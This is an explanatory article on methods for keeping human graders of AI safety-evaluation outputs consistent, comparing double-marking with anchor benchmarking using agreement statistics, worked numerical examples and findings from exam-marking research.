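# Keeping human graders of AI outputs consistent: double-marking compared with anchor benchmarking

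## Who grades model outputs in safety evaluations, and how their scores go wrong

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a test of whether the model can do something dangerous, or will do something harmful when a user asks for it. A program can score some of these tests, for example multiple-choice questions. Others produce free text, and then somebody has to read the text and decide what it is worth. The people who do this are graders, and they work from a rubric, the written criteria by which a grader turns an output into a score. (Examination boards have done the same job for much longer and call it a mark scheme.)

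Two graders using the same rubric often give the same output different scores. Moderation is any procedure that checks or adjusts graders' scores so that they follow one standard. In double-marking, two graders score the same output independently. A rule such as averaging then combines their scores, or a third person or a discussion settles the disagreement, which is called adjudication. In anchor benchmarking, all graders score a shared set of outputs, called anchors, whose scores senior graders have usually agreed in advance. Comparing each grader's scores with these agreed scores, called definitive marks, shows who has strayed from the standard. Some anchors can be hidden in a grader's ordinary work, and these are called seeds.

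### Where human grades come in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models. For dangerous subjects it prefers open-ended questions to multiple choice, partly because a model can find the right option by ruling out the wrong ones. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, described the institute's procedure in September 2024. Staff write each question together with grading guidance that spells out what makes an answer correct, partially correct or incorrect. The two have to match, so if full marks require two items from a list of five, the question has to ask for two. People or models then answer the questions, and staff revise whatever proved hard to grade, usually over two or three rounds.

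The answers run from 100 to 400 words, and the graders typically have PhDs in the relevant discipline. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen find it useful to have several experts grade the same answers, since disagreement can be a sign of poor guidance or of a poor grader. (Which of the two it is takes further work to find out, often by reading the graders' explanations one by one.)

Experts are too slow and expensive to grade every output, so an autograder, a language model that scores another model's outputs against a rubric, does most of the grading. Human grades are used to check its accuracy. When a much more capable model arrives, or one from an unfamiliar family, experts typically grade 50 of its answers for each question set, and the institute compares the autograder's scores with theirs. For finished question sets, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give typical values of 0.75 to 0.90 for Krippendorff's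 alpha, an agreement statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They give these values in a passage on how well the autograder matches an expert, so the values may not measure agreement between two experts.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, still refers readers to the 2024 post for the method behind the institute's two private test sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with over 280 open-ended questions. As of late October 2026, the AISI blog lists no replacement for that post. But AISI has become more explicit about the need for checking, and wrote in July 2025 that evaluators need to test an autograder on the specific task before they can use it with confidence.

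People also grade refusal and harmfulness. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety evaluation, two people labelled 185 responses to harmful requests without knowing which model had written them or what the automatic labels were. They agreed on whether the model had refused in 183 of the 185 cases. After the few open cases were adjudicated, the researchers used the two people's labels as the reference for checking two language-model judges.

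Refusal is among the easiest things to grade. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, for three pairs of human annotators. Kappa was 0.74 to 0.82 for explicit refusal, 0.49 to 0.61 for the boundary between substantive assistance and cautious partial compliance, and only 0.16 to 0.50 on a five-point scale. The annotators agreed less on how much the model helped than on whether it refused, and how much it helped is often what matters for misuse.

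Autograders are often defended on the grounds that they agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a system for collecting evidence under the EU's code of practice for AI, makes this comparison with two blind human raters. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark outside safety, accepts its autograder because it matched human markers exactly 87.4% of the time, against 88.6% between the markers themselves. This argument is reasonable when the human graders are good, but when they agree on little, even a bad autograder can meet the standard.

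*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests. If people did the grading, the developer must at least give their qualifications and any institutional affiliation, describe their instructions, and state whether they graded blind and whether agreement was high. For full credit, the developer must also state how many graders there were, how it recruited them, how many scored each item independently and how it settled disagreements, and give an agreement statistic such as kappa or alpha. A developer that used an autograder must state whether anyone checked the autograder against human experts or another autograder. The standard asks developers to note any grader training, but not to report how far graders' marks differed from the agreed marks.

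Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in full or in part. No report met the other seven. Reed and colleagues used a form of double-marking, in which two analysts independently applied the criteria to most evaluations. All three authors then met to settle the differences, using a majority vote in a small number of cases. McCaslin and colleagues had designed the criteria to leave little to subjective judgment, but Reed and colleagues still found some unavoidable.

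### The measurement equation

A simple equation describes what happens when a grader gives a score:

score = quality of the output − grader's severity + random error

Quality is the score that the output deserves under the rubric. Severity is a grader's steady tendency to score the same outputs lower than other graders do, so it has a minus sign. A lenient grader has negative severity, which raises the score. Random error is whatever is left, such as the effect of a missed sentence, temporary tiredness, or an arbitrary choice between a 6 and a 7. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from AISI, builds on the same idea, with separate terms for the grader, the model and the question.

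An invented example puts numbers on this. Ten graders have 1,000 answers to score on a scale from 0 to 10. The true quality of the answers varies with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 2.0. Severity varies between graders with a standard deviation of 0.6, and random error has one of 1.0. If the three are independent, their squares add up to the variance of the scores:

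2.0² + 0.6² + 1.0² = 4.00 + 0.36 + 1.00 = 5.36

The reliability of the scores is the share of this variation that comes from the outputs rather than the graders. Here it is 4.00 / 5.36, or about 0.75.

In the example, a single score typically differs from the true score by about 1.2 marks (the square root of 1.36), and two graders of the same answer typically differ by about 1.6. If answers scoring 5 or more count as dangerous, an answer whose true score is 5.5 should be among them. But assuming the errors follow a bell curve, and ignoring rounding to whole marks, a randomly chosen grader would score it below 5 about one time in three.

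Averaging many scores reduces a grader's random error but not their severity, which is the same in every score. If one grader scores 50 answers from a new model, the random errors mostly cancel, and their effect on the average score shrinks from 1.0 to about 0.14. An autograder tuned to match this grader would reproduce their severity too. If one grader scores all of model A's answers and another scores all of model B's, differences in severity alone would typically open a gap of about 0.85 marks between two equally capable models.

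### The main faults

Severity is the best-behaved fault, in the sense that anyone who knows its size can subtract it. Three others are more awkward.

Inconsistency is random error that is larger than it should be. An inconsistent grader may have a normal average score, so comparing averages won't reveal the problem. In the running example, a grader whose random error had a standard deviation of 2.0 would add as much variation to the scores as the answers do.

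Some graders keep their scores near the middle of the scale, perhaps because a 5 is easier to defend than a 1 or a 9. If a grader halves every distance from the midpoint, an answer worth 9 gets a 7 and an answer worth 1 gets a 3. The spread due to real quality falls from 2.0 to 1.0 while the random error stays the same, so the share of variation in this grader's scores that comes from the answers drops from 80% to 50%. The worst effect for safety work is that the very dangerous answers, which evaluators most want to find, lose the most marks.

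Drift is change over time in how a grader, or a whole team, applies the rubric. A grader might start out lenient and become stricter after marking a hundred poor answers, and so score a model higher in the first week than an identical one in the third. *Watson & Holmes* gives the possible influence of a grader's "grading history" as one reason for automating its marking, though it does not measure the effect. Comparing graders with each other can reveal drift in one person, but not drift that the whole team shares.

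### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs to which two graders give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it makes graders look more reliable than they are whenever one label is much more common than the others, because two graders who nearly always answer "safe" will agree most of the time even if they don't read the outputs.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that would come about by chance if each grader handed out labels at random, in the same proportions as before:

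kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Consider two graders who each label 100 outputs, nearly all of them safe (the counts are invented):

| | Grader B: safe | Grader B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: safe | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Grader A: unsafe | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 90 of the 100 outputs. But each calls 94% of outputs safe, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11. It is this low because, as the table shows, at least one grader called 11 outputs unsafe, but both did so for only one. If the set were half safe and half unsafe, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

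Percentage agreement can also be high while kappa is low in real data. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) compared two classifiers meant to block controversial questions. They agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was only 0.09. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health safety, a language model agreed with one expert on 86.8% of verdicts and with another on 80.0%, but kappa was 0.327 for the first expert and 0.387 for the second. The model was therefore closer to the first expert by percentage agreement and closer to the second by kappa.

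Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for more than two graders, and it copes with gaps where some graders skipped some outputs:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between scores for the same output. Expected disagreement is the average difference between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. The user chooses how to measure these differences, which matters on a long scale. Plain kappa treats a 6 against a 7 as just as large a disagreement as a 1 against a 10, whereas alpha can treat it as a smaller one. With squared differences, the running example has an observed disagreement of 2.72 and an expected disagreement of 10.72, so alpha is about 0.75, the same as the reliability.

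Neither raw percentage agreement nor a chance-corrected statistic such as kappa or alpha is enough on its own. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether language-model judges gave the same verdict on a response in six languages. One judge's safety verdicts matched 98.67% of the time, but with an alpha of only 0.09. Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that very lopsided labels can lower alpha and kappa even when judges rarely differ, so they publish the raw percentages as well. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, the two annotators never marked a response as hedging, which left kappa undefined for that feature. A low kappa on a set with very few unsafe outputs is perhaps best read as a sign that there are too few unsafe cases to measure agreement, which grading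 more of them would fix. Where there is room for it, the full table of counts is more useful than either number.

Alpha also doesn't separate the terms of the measurement equation. In a simulated data set, Dubois and colleagues found an alpha below zero, which looks like erratic grading, although most of the disagreement came from steady differences in how high the graders scored. Alpha rose substantially once they removed each grader's average shift. Graders who differ in this way need their marks adjusted, while erratic graders would need retraining or replacing.

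### Agreeing and being wrong

All of these statistics compare graders only with each other, so they can't show whether the scores are correct. If two graders each score every answer exactly one mark too low, their kappa is 1 even though every score is wrong.

The rubric itself can cause graders to share a mistake of this kind. Kraus and Kroll recount how UCLA researchers sorted television programmes into categories of violence and worked hard to get their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

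*Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, December 2024) describes how AISI asks models for complete laboratory instructions and scores them from 0 to 10, where 5 or more means that the plan is feasible. An autograder scores each plan ten times, and AISI takes the median. Two human experts then grade five of the "feasible" plans for each task. In a case study on genetically modifying petunias, the experts downgraded more than 70% of the plans they checked. A common reason was that the rubric required the plan to name its vector (the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant), but the autograder tended to accept a generic one. Taking the median of ten scores doesn't correct this leniency, because all ten come from the same autograder.

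The 70% should be read with caution because the sample was small and contained only plans that had scored 5 or more. The check could therefore catch plans that the autograder had wrongly called feasible, but not plans that it had wrongly rejected. The experts may also have been wrong about what would work. They followed the rubric closely, and Pencharz and colleagues leave open whether naming the vector makes much difference to success in the laboratory. If it doesn't, the experts were applying a faulty standard. Some of this uncertainty can only be resolved by laboratory work, and for its 2025 report AISI arranged for selected protocols to be carried out in a real laboratory to check the rubric's scores.

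## Double-marking: the procedure, the arithmetic and the evidence

A second grader can notice a sentence that the first one missed, or bring an unusual score closer to the rest. But two people who follow the same faulty rubric will usually make the same mistake. The benefit of double-marking therefore depends on how much of the error comes from individual graders, which examination researchers have tried to measure since the 1940s.

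### Pairing the graders

If the ten graders in the running example double-mark all 1,000 answers, they produce 2,000 scores, or 200 each. The simplest arrangement is five fixed pairs, but two lenient graders may land in the same pair, and then all 200 of their answers tend to score too high. Ten graders can form 45 different pairs, and spreading the answers at random over all 45 gives each pair about 22. Some answers still go to two lenient graders, but those answers are spread across models and topics.

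The organiser might also pair a severe grader with a lenient one so that their biases cancel. Two studies of exam marking found no advantage in this over random pairing. *Double Marking Revisited* (Brooks, 2004) reports that Wood and Quinn found little difference between the two methods in their 1976 work on English essays. *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE* (Fearnley, 2005) found that deliberate pairing helped slightly fewer examiners than random pairing did. This may be partly because the exam board's records of each examiner's severity and consistency were based on only 15 to 25 re-marked scripts.

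### Blind and seen second marking

The second grader can work blind, with only the output and the rubric, or can see the first grader's score and notes, which makes the two agree much more closely. In 1979 Murphy gave senior examiners 100 exam scripts that still carried the first examiner's marks and comments, and 100 that did not. According to *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), by England's exams regulator, Ofqual, the two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.94 and an average difference of 2.7 marks when the second examiner could see the first marks, compared with 0.87 and 5.5 marks when they were removed.

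Murphy used different scripts for the two conditions, so the scripts may explain part of the gap. Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, used the same 200 Classical Greek scripts in both conditions. Experienced examiners matched the first mark exactly on 17% of scripts when they marked blind and on 50% when they could see the first mark.

Senior examiners seem to be susceptible to this too. One in Fearnley's study marked English scripts that already carried the marks of two junior colleagues. The senior examiner's marks correlated with theirs at 0.96 and 0.92, compared with an average of 0.83 with all the examiners in that part of the study.

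High agreement between a first grader and a second who could see the score is therefore weak evidence of reliability. Seen marking can still be useful for correcting mistakes, because the first grader's notes may point to something the second would have missed. In Ofqual's own trial, examiners who reviewed a script with the original marks visible came closer to an estimate of the true mark than examiners who re-marked it blind and alone. Evaluators need blind marking if they want to average two independent scores, but a review may work as well if they only want to catch mistakes. With model outputs, the organiser should also hide the model's name and any autograder score.

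### What a second score is worth

The measurement equation still holds when two graders' scores are averaged:

average score = quality of the output − average severity + average random error

Quality is the same for both graders, so averaging their scores doesn't change it. Severity and random error are independent between two graders picked at random, so averaging halves the variance of each. In the running example, the error variance falls from 1.36 to 0.68 (0.18 from severity and 0.50 from random error), and reliability rises from 0.75 to 4.00 / 4.68, or 0.85.

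The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result from the reliability alone, for any number of graders k:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single score. For two graders (k = 2) and r = 0.746 (the unrounded figure), the result is 1.492 / 1.746, or 0.85. The table extends the calculation to four graders. Its last column uses the earlier example of the dangerous answer whose true score is 5.5.

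| Graders per answer | Error variance | Typical error (marks) | Reliability | Chance of scoring the 5.5 answer below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.17 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 20% |

Adding a second grader helps most, and each further grader helps less. A pair still gets this borderline answer wrong more than a quarter of the time.

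The formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent, and averaging does not reduce errors they share. If a gap in the rubric leads everyone to give half a mark too much, the average will be half a mark too high however many graders there are. The same goes for drift that affects the whole team.

Graders can also share mistakes about particular answers, for example if confident prose impresses them all. Suppose that shared mistakes account for 0.40 of the 1.00 of random error variance. The error variance of a pair is then 0.18 + 0.30 + 0.40, or 0.88, instead of 0.68. But the correlation between the two graders would rise from 0.75 to 0.82, because comparing their scores can't distinguish a shared mistake from a real difference in quality. An evaluator who used that correlation in the Spearman-Brown formula would overestimate the reliability of both a single score and the average.

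### When the two scores differ

Most procedures require action only when two marks differ by more than a set tolerance. Vidal Rodeiro set the tolerance at 10% of the mark range, or 6 marks out of 60 for the Greek paper. When the difference was larger, the principal examiner, the most senior one for the paper, decided the final mark. This happened for 16 of the 400 blind re-marks, or 4%. Halving the tolerance would have raised the share to 17.5%. In the running example, assuming bell-shaped errors, two graders would differ by more than 2 marks on about 225 of the 1,000 answers and by more than 3 on about 70.

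Even a small difference between two scores carries information, and averaging the scores uses it. Ofqual tested a rule that kept the original mark whenever the second examiner's was within 2 or 3 marks of it. The rule produced marks further from the estimated true marks than using the second examiner's mark did, and the 3-mark tolerance did worse than the 2-mark one.

For larger differences there is a real choice of rule. Taking the higher score is tempting in safety work, because missing a dangerous answer is usually worse than raising a false alarm. The next table applies three rules to two borderline answers in the running example:

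| Rule | Dangerous answer (true score 5.5) gets less than 5 | Harmless answer (true score 4.5) gets 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| One grader's score | 33% | 33% |
| Average of two | 27% | 27% |
| Higher of two | 11% | 56% |

Taking the higher of the two scores misses far fewer dangerous answers but produces many more false alarms. If graders apply this rule to every answer, it also raises the average score by about 0.66 marks. The rule's mean squared error is 1.36, the same as one grader's, because the upward bias offsets the entire benefit of the second score. The rule makes sense for choosing which answers to review more closely, but it is a poor way to estimate a model's capability.

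Taking the senior grader's score makes sense if the senior is a much better judge. Records from the exam board OCR, which hides seeds in its examiners' work, give some idea of how much better. The records for the summers of 2015 to 2018 include 10,786 seeds from 724 papers. Each seed had a definitive mark, usually set by the principal examiner, and marks from at least five assistant examiners. One can judge the two kinds of mark by how well they correlate with the same candidates' results in other exams.

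By this test, a single assistant's mark was noticeably worse than the definitive mark, the average of two assistants' marks was very slightly worse, and the average of three or more was better. One principal examiner was therefore equivalent to between two and three assistants. Pooling all the assistants' marks helped most in subjects other than science, mathematics and languages. In those other subjects, the mean correlation was 0.744 for definitive marks and 0.771 for pooled marks, compared with 0.788 and 0.793 in science and mathematics.

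Results in other exams are only an indirect test, though. Assistants may be more easily impressed by general signs of ability, such as fluent writing, which would raise the correlation with those results without making the marks more correct. Being swayed by such signs would be a serious fault in a grader of laboratory plans.

If a senior is worth 2.5 of the graders in the running example, the senior's error variance is 0.54. Averaging the senior's score with an ordinary grader's lowers the variance to 0.48, so discarding the ordinary grader's score reduces reliability even here. Plain averaging is worse than using the senior's score alone only when the ordinary grader's error variance is more than three times the senior's. Giving the senior 2.5 times the weight lowers the variance further, to 0.39. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) reports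 that Cresswell derived weights of this sort in 1983, after showing that simple addition rarely gives the most reliable total.

Adjudication uses a fresh judgement instead of a formula. Massey and Foulkes argued in 1994 that the further apart two marks are, the more likely it is that one examiner has seen something the other has missed. The average of the two is then a poor guess. Vidal Rodeiro's results fit this, though the sample is small. The principal examiner's decision matched the average of the two earlier marks in only 4 of the 16 cases.

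Ofqual tried adjudication by discussion with 32 senior examiners and three exam papers. Two examiners marked each script blind, then compared their marks and settled the differences by phone, which took about six minutes a script. Their marks often differed because one examiner had overlooked something that deserved credit, or because they had read an unclear phrase differently. After discussion, 86% of the agreed marks were within 2 marks of the estimated true mark, compared with 74% of the original marks. A review with the original marks visible came second, about 5 or 6 percentage points behind.

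The comparison somewhat favours discussion, because the estimated true mark was an average of blind marks that included each pair's initial marks. Ofqual also did not test a plain average of two blind marks, so it is hard to know how much the discussion added.

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used double-marking in a safety evaluation of AI agents that operate a phone. The evaluation presents an agent with a risky moment, such as a payment screen, and classes its next action as safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful. Two experts who worked in the internet industry and knew mobile apps well labelled outputs from eight agents. They did not see the agent's name, the reference answer, the automatic score or each other's labels. A third expert settled the unresolved cases.

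The two experts agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative outputs, with a kappa of 0.78. On 40 borderline outputs kappa was 0.75, but the sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 0.91. Both figures describe the labels before adjudication, so they don't measure how good the third expert's decisions were.

An adjudicator who sees only disagreements misses cases where both graders made the same mistake. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a study of when a safety system should intervene, describes a partial remedy. Two people labelled 27,819 cases with one of four actions, from allowing a request to refusing it, and agreed on 85.5%. The adjudicators received the 4,032 disagreements and another 932 cases in which the two people agreed but a model's independent assessment differed from theirs. Checking for shared mistakes this way takes little extra work, although the model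 may make some of the same mistakes.

Adjudicators can also spend most of their time on differences that don't matter. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), an evaluation of a medical AI system, two raters agreed directly on 326 of 500 items. Of the cases that went to adjudication, 39% involved interchangeable answers, 36% a clinically insignificant difference and only 8% a clinically significant one. A tolerance based on consequences might have kept many cases in the first two groups from going to adjudication.

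### Marking only a sample twice

Scoring everything twice doubles the grading work, so some organisations double-mark only a random sample. In the consensual form, two graders of equal standing compare their scores and agree on a final score for each item in the sample. In the hierarchical form, a senior grader re-marks the sample, and the senior grader's scores are final.

English exam boards have long used a hierarchical version of double-marking. Meadows and Billington describe how senior examiners re-mark some of each examiner's scripts with the first marks visible. If an examiner is consistently severe or lenient, the board adjusts all of that examiner's marks. If an examiner is erratic, someone else re-marks the whole batch. Boards usually leave small differences alone, partly because another sample of scripts might have suggested a different adjustment. In the running example, comparing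 a grader with a senior on 20 answers would measure their difference in severity with a standard error of about 0.3 marks. Severity typically amounts to 0.6 marks, so the sample would identify the most severe and most lenient graders but could not justify small corrections.

*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, mixed the two forms. Two annotators labelled a sample of about 500 prompts, with kappa between 0.82 and 0.89 for the three decisions they had to make. They differed on the final label for 45 prompts and settled these with the project's advisor. Because their agreement was high, a single annotator labelled each of the remaining 10,254 prompts.

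Double-marking only a sample is a sensible way to save work, but it corrects labels only in that sample. If annotators disagree at the same rate on the remaining items, a second annotator would have chosen a different label for roughly 900 of them.

### What the exam studies found

The case for using several examiners began with Wiseman, who in 1949 had four examiners independently mark each composition by eleven-year-olds. They marked by general impression instead of point by point, and he added up their marks. He chose examiners who were consistent when they re-marked the same compositions, but he did not want them to agree too closely with each other, since each might notice different merits. Brooks gives Wiseman's highest reliability as 0.946, close to what one would expect of an objective test. Later researchers, including Lucas, questioned whether Wiseman had measured agreement between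 examiners or only how consistently the same examiners repeated their own marks. Consistency with one's own marks is easier to achieve, because an examiner who is severe the first time is also severe the second time.

Head's study of biology essays used 290 scripts from a 1964 exam for 16-year-olds, and four experienced teachers marked all of them. The average correlation between single teachers was 0.64. Between averages of two teachers it was 0.84, which is better than the 0.78 that the Spearman-Brown formula gives. (One possible explanation is that some of the pairs had a teacher in common, which would inflate the correlation.)

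In Lucas's Australian study, six examiners marked the same 44 biology essays on a scale from 0 to 6 during their official exam marking. All six gave the same mark to only one essay. Fearnley quotes Lucas's correlations as 0.51 for single examiners and 0.71 for pairs, which is close to the 0.68 the formula gives for pairs. A third and fourth examiner improved reliability further, but by less than the second had.

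Wood and Quinn distinguished bias from inconsistency and thought inconsistency the greater threat, because a steady bias is easy to correct. Ten examiners marked 100 English scripts by general impression, and the researchers examined all 45 possible pairs. Every pair was more consistent than the most consistent single examiner. Averaging also brought the marks closer together, because two examiners rarely both think an essay brilliant, but the averages still separated good scripts from bad ones better than single marks did.

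By the time Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* appeared in 2014, none of the boards offering general qualifications in England still double-marked in the full sense, and recent studies had found only small gains.

In Fearnley's study, 16 examiners marked the same 100 scripts blind for each of two papers, one in English and one in business studies. Fearnley compared their marks with those of a senior examiner who also worked blind. In English, single examiners were on average 3.9 marks out of 54 away from the senior examiner, and random pairs were 3.1 away. In business studies, single examiners were 5.2 marks out of 55 away and pairs were 4.5 away. Only 4 of the 16 English examiners and 5 of the 16 in business studies became significantly more accurate when paired, and one in business studies became less accurate. Fearnley put the largest gain at about a sixth of a grade and doubted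 that it was worth the effort.

Black's study, the largest, used 512,224 marks that examiners gave to seeds in six subjects during live marking for OCR. Double-marking made the marks only slightly more reliable and barely changed how many students would receive the right grade. Black did not model discussion between the two examiners, so the result applies to combining marks and not to adjudication.

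### Why the later gains were smaller

Ofqual tentatively suggests that the exams had changed since the 1980s. If the newer ones were easier to mark consistently, the Spearman-Brown formula would explain much of why double-marking them gained less. By that formula, a second examiner raises reliability from 0.51 to 0.68, but only from 0.90 to 0.95. Blind marks on Vidal Rodeiro's Greek paper already correlated at about 0.95, so a second examiner could improve reliability very little.

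The studies also used different measures. Head and Lucas measured how well examiners' marks correlated with each other, and a correlation is unaffected by leniency that the whole group shares. Fearnley measured how far the marks were from a senior examiner's. In business studies, the 16 blind examiners gave an average of 25.6 marks and the senior examiner gave 22.8, so even an average of all 16 would have been 2.8 marks too high by the senior examiner's standard.

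Averaging more juniors' marks also doesn't remove the senior's own random error from the comparison. If the senior had been perfectly accurate and the juniors' errors independent, pairing juniors would have cut the typical distance from the senior's mark by about 29%. The distance fell by about 20% in English and 13% in business studies. This doesn't show who was right about the business scripts, since the senior may have been too harsh.

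Black's test was even harder because a student's grade depends on many questions. Random errors on separate questions partly cancel in the total, so reducing the error on each one changes few grades.

The older studies may be the better guide for safety evaluations, at least for long free-text answers, because grading how much a model helped with a harmful task is a lot like grading an essay. A second grader adds less when the question is whether the model explicitly refused, because human annotators already tend to agree on that.

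### Consensus and correctness

In 1967 Cox objected that adding examiners does not make them agree about an essay, and called it "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". For example, one grader might score laboratory plans only for completeness and another only for clarity. If both are perfectly consistent, their average will be the same each time they repeat the exercise, but a different pair of graders might produce quite different scores.

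In 1969 Pilliner showed statistically that Cox was right only where examiners are highly consistent with themselves but agree poorly with each other. Where they agree fairly well, the average expresses their consensus, and it does so more reliably as the team grows. Wood and Quinn later suggested that correlations of 0.50 to 0.60 between examiners were enough to meet Cox's objection while leaving room for different points of view. Evaluators should probably check the correlation between their graders before averaging their marks, because at a correlation of 0.20 the average of two graders has a reliability of only 0.33.

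Pilliner's reply seems right, but it only defends the average as a measure of consensus. Wiseman defined the true mark as the pooled judgement of an infinite number of markers, and under that definition markers cannot all share a bias. Brooks points out that exam boards use another definition, in which a mark is truer the more senior the examiner. Either definition may do for the merit of an essay, where some disagreement is legitimate. But whether a laboratory plan would work is a question of fact, and both the group and the senior expert can be wrong about it.

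Gray and Bramley disagreed about how well double-marking works, in two unpublished 2010 papers for Cambridge Assessment that Ofqual summarises. Gray argued that if one or both examiners are inconsistent, the outcome of double-marking for any given script is "entirely unpredictable". Re-marking by a senior examiner at least aims at the standard of someone presumably more consistent. Bramley worked through the possible outcomes mathematically and found double-marking never worse than single marking and sometimes better, though the improvement was smaller than one might expect.

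The running example suggests that Bramley is right about the method as a whole and that Gray is right that an individual answer can come out worse. Suppose one grader's random error has a standard deviation of 2.0 instead of 1.0, which gives an error variance of 4.36, and the other is an ordinary grader with an error variance of 1.36. The average of their scores has an error variance of 1.43, which is slightly worse than the ordinary grader alone and far better than the erratic one alone. With single marking, nobody knows in advance which of the two will mark an answer, and the expected error variance is 2.86, so pairing them halves it.

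Double-marking also helps to find an erratic grader. A pair that includes one would differ by more than 2 marks on about 40% of answers, compared with 22% for two ordinary graders. If the organiser rotates the pairs, the erratic grader's name will keep turning up in the disagreements.

### Deference and defensive scores

Discussion improves scores only if both graders are willing to defend their view. One examiner in Ofqual's trial worried that a more forceful personality would have too much influence. None of the 31 who answered the questionnaire found it generally difficult to reach agreement, which could mean that most differences were oversights, or that somebody often gave way. If a junior grader always defers, the final score is just the senior's, for twice the work. The organiser can watch for this by recording both scores before the discussion and counting how often each grader changes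 theirs.

A grader can also avoid disagreement in advance by keeping to the middle of the scale, which is known as "defensive" marking. Suppose that answers in the running example average 5 and a grader thinks one deserves a 9. That 9 probably includes some of the grader's own error, so the best guess at the partner's score is 5 + 0.75 × 4, or 8. A grader who mainly wants to match the partner therefore has an incentive to write down an 8. If both graders do this, they agree more closely, but the most dangerous answers get lower scores.

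This effect is inferred from graders' incentives, not measured, but organisations that rank or pay graders by their agreement rate risk encouraging it. They can test for it by telling graders which items will get a second score, then comparing the spread of their scores on those items with the spread on the rest.

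## Anchor benchmarking: the procedure, the arithmetic and the evidence

An anchor already has an agreed mark, so an organiser can tell which of two disagreeing graders is wrong, or whether the whole team is. The method depends on the agreed marks being right, and judging a single grader fairly takes more anchors than one might expect.

### Choosing the anchors and agreeing their marks

The anchors should cover the whole scale, and picking answers at random won't achieve this. If quality in the running example averages 5, only about 2% of answers deserve a 9 or more, and more than half of all random sets of 25 would contain no such answers.

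In *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?*, Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023) chose five letters by Dutch primary-school pupils as anchors for a scale of writing quality. They took the letters from a pool that juries of three people had already scored independently. One letter was of average quality, and the other four were one and two standard deviations above and below average. At each level, they looked for a typical letter on which the three scorers had agreed closely.

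Clear examples like these are good for explaining a standard. Graders also need hard cases, such as a laboratory plan that is complete except for one vital step, or a refusal that gives away half the answer. (Hard cases can double as rulings on points that the rubric leaves unclear.)

Exam boards are fairly relaxed about how they set definitive marks. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) describes the practice at AQA, OCR, Pearson and WJEC. One or more senior examiners usually set the mark, often including the principal examiner. The boards keep no formal record of who set the mark for each seed.

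Evaluators could do better with little extra work by having two or three senior graders score each candidate anchor blind, then discuss it and write down the agreed mark and the reason for it. The blind scores are worth keeping because they show how much doubt there was. If three seniors gave a plan 4, 6 and 8, 6 may be a sensible compromise, but it is a poor mark to test other graders against. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira's update of *Marking consistency metrics*, which uses data from summer 2017, notes that some exam answers have more than one legitimate mark but the boards' systems store only one, so an examiner who gives another appears to have made an error.

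### Open anchors for teaching, hidden ones for checking

Graders can study anchors to learn the standard, and an organiser can use them to find out which graders have departed from it.

The procedure begins with training. *Online standardisation*, by Morin, Holmes and Black, describes how English exam boards now train most of their examiners. On some exam papers, examiners first browse real scripts alongside a provisional mark scheme. Examiners then mark a practice set, usually 5 to 10 scripts or 5 to 10 responses to each question. Afterwards they can sometimes see the definitive marks, with notes on the script and a written rationale. They then take a qualifying test on another set of pre-marked work. Those whose marks are too far from the principal examiner's usually get a second set, which they have to pass before they can mark real scripts.

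The rationale matters because a grader can give the right mark for the wrong reason. Suppose a plan's definitive mark is 4 because it leaves out a vital step, and a grader gives it 4 for being badly organised. The grader passes, and then gives a low mark to the next plan that is badly organised but would work. Morin and colleagues surveyed 12,681 examiners, and fewer than half said they could see clear rationales. Those who could tended to read them only when their own mark differed from the definitive one. An organiser could require graders to read every rationale.

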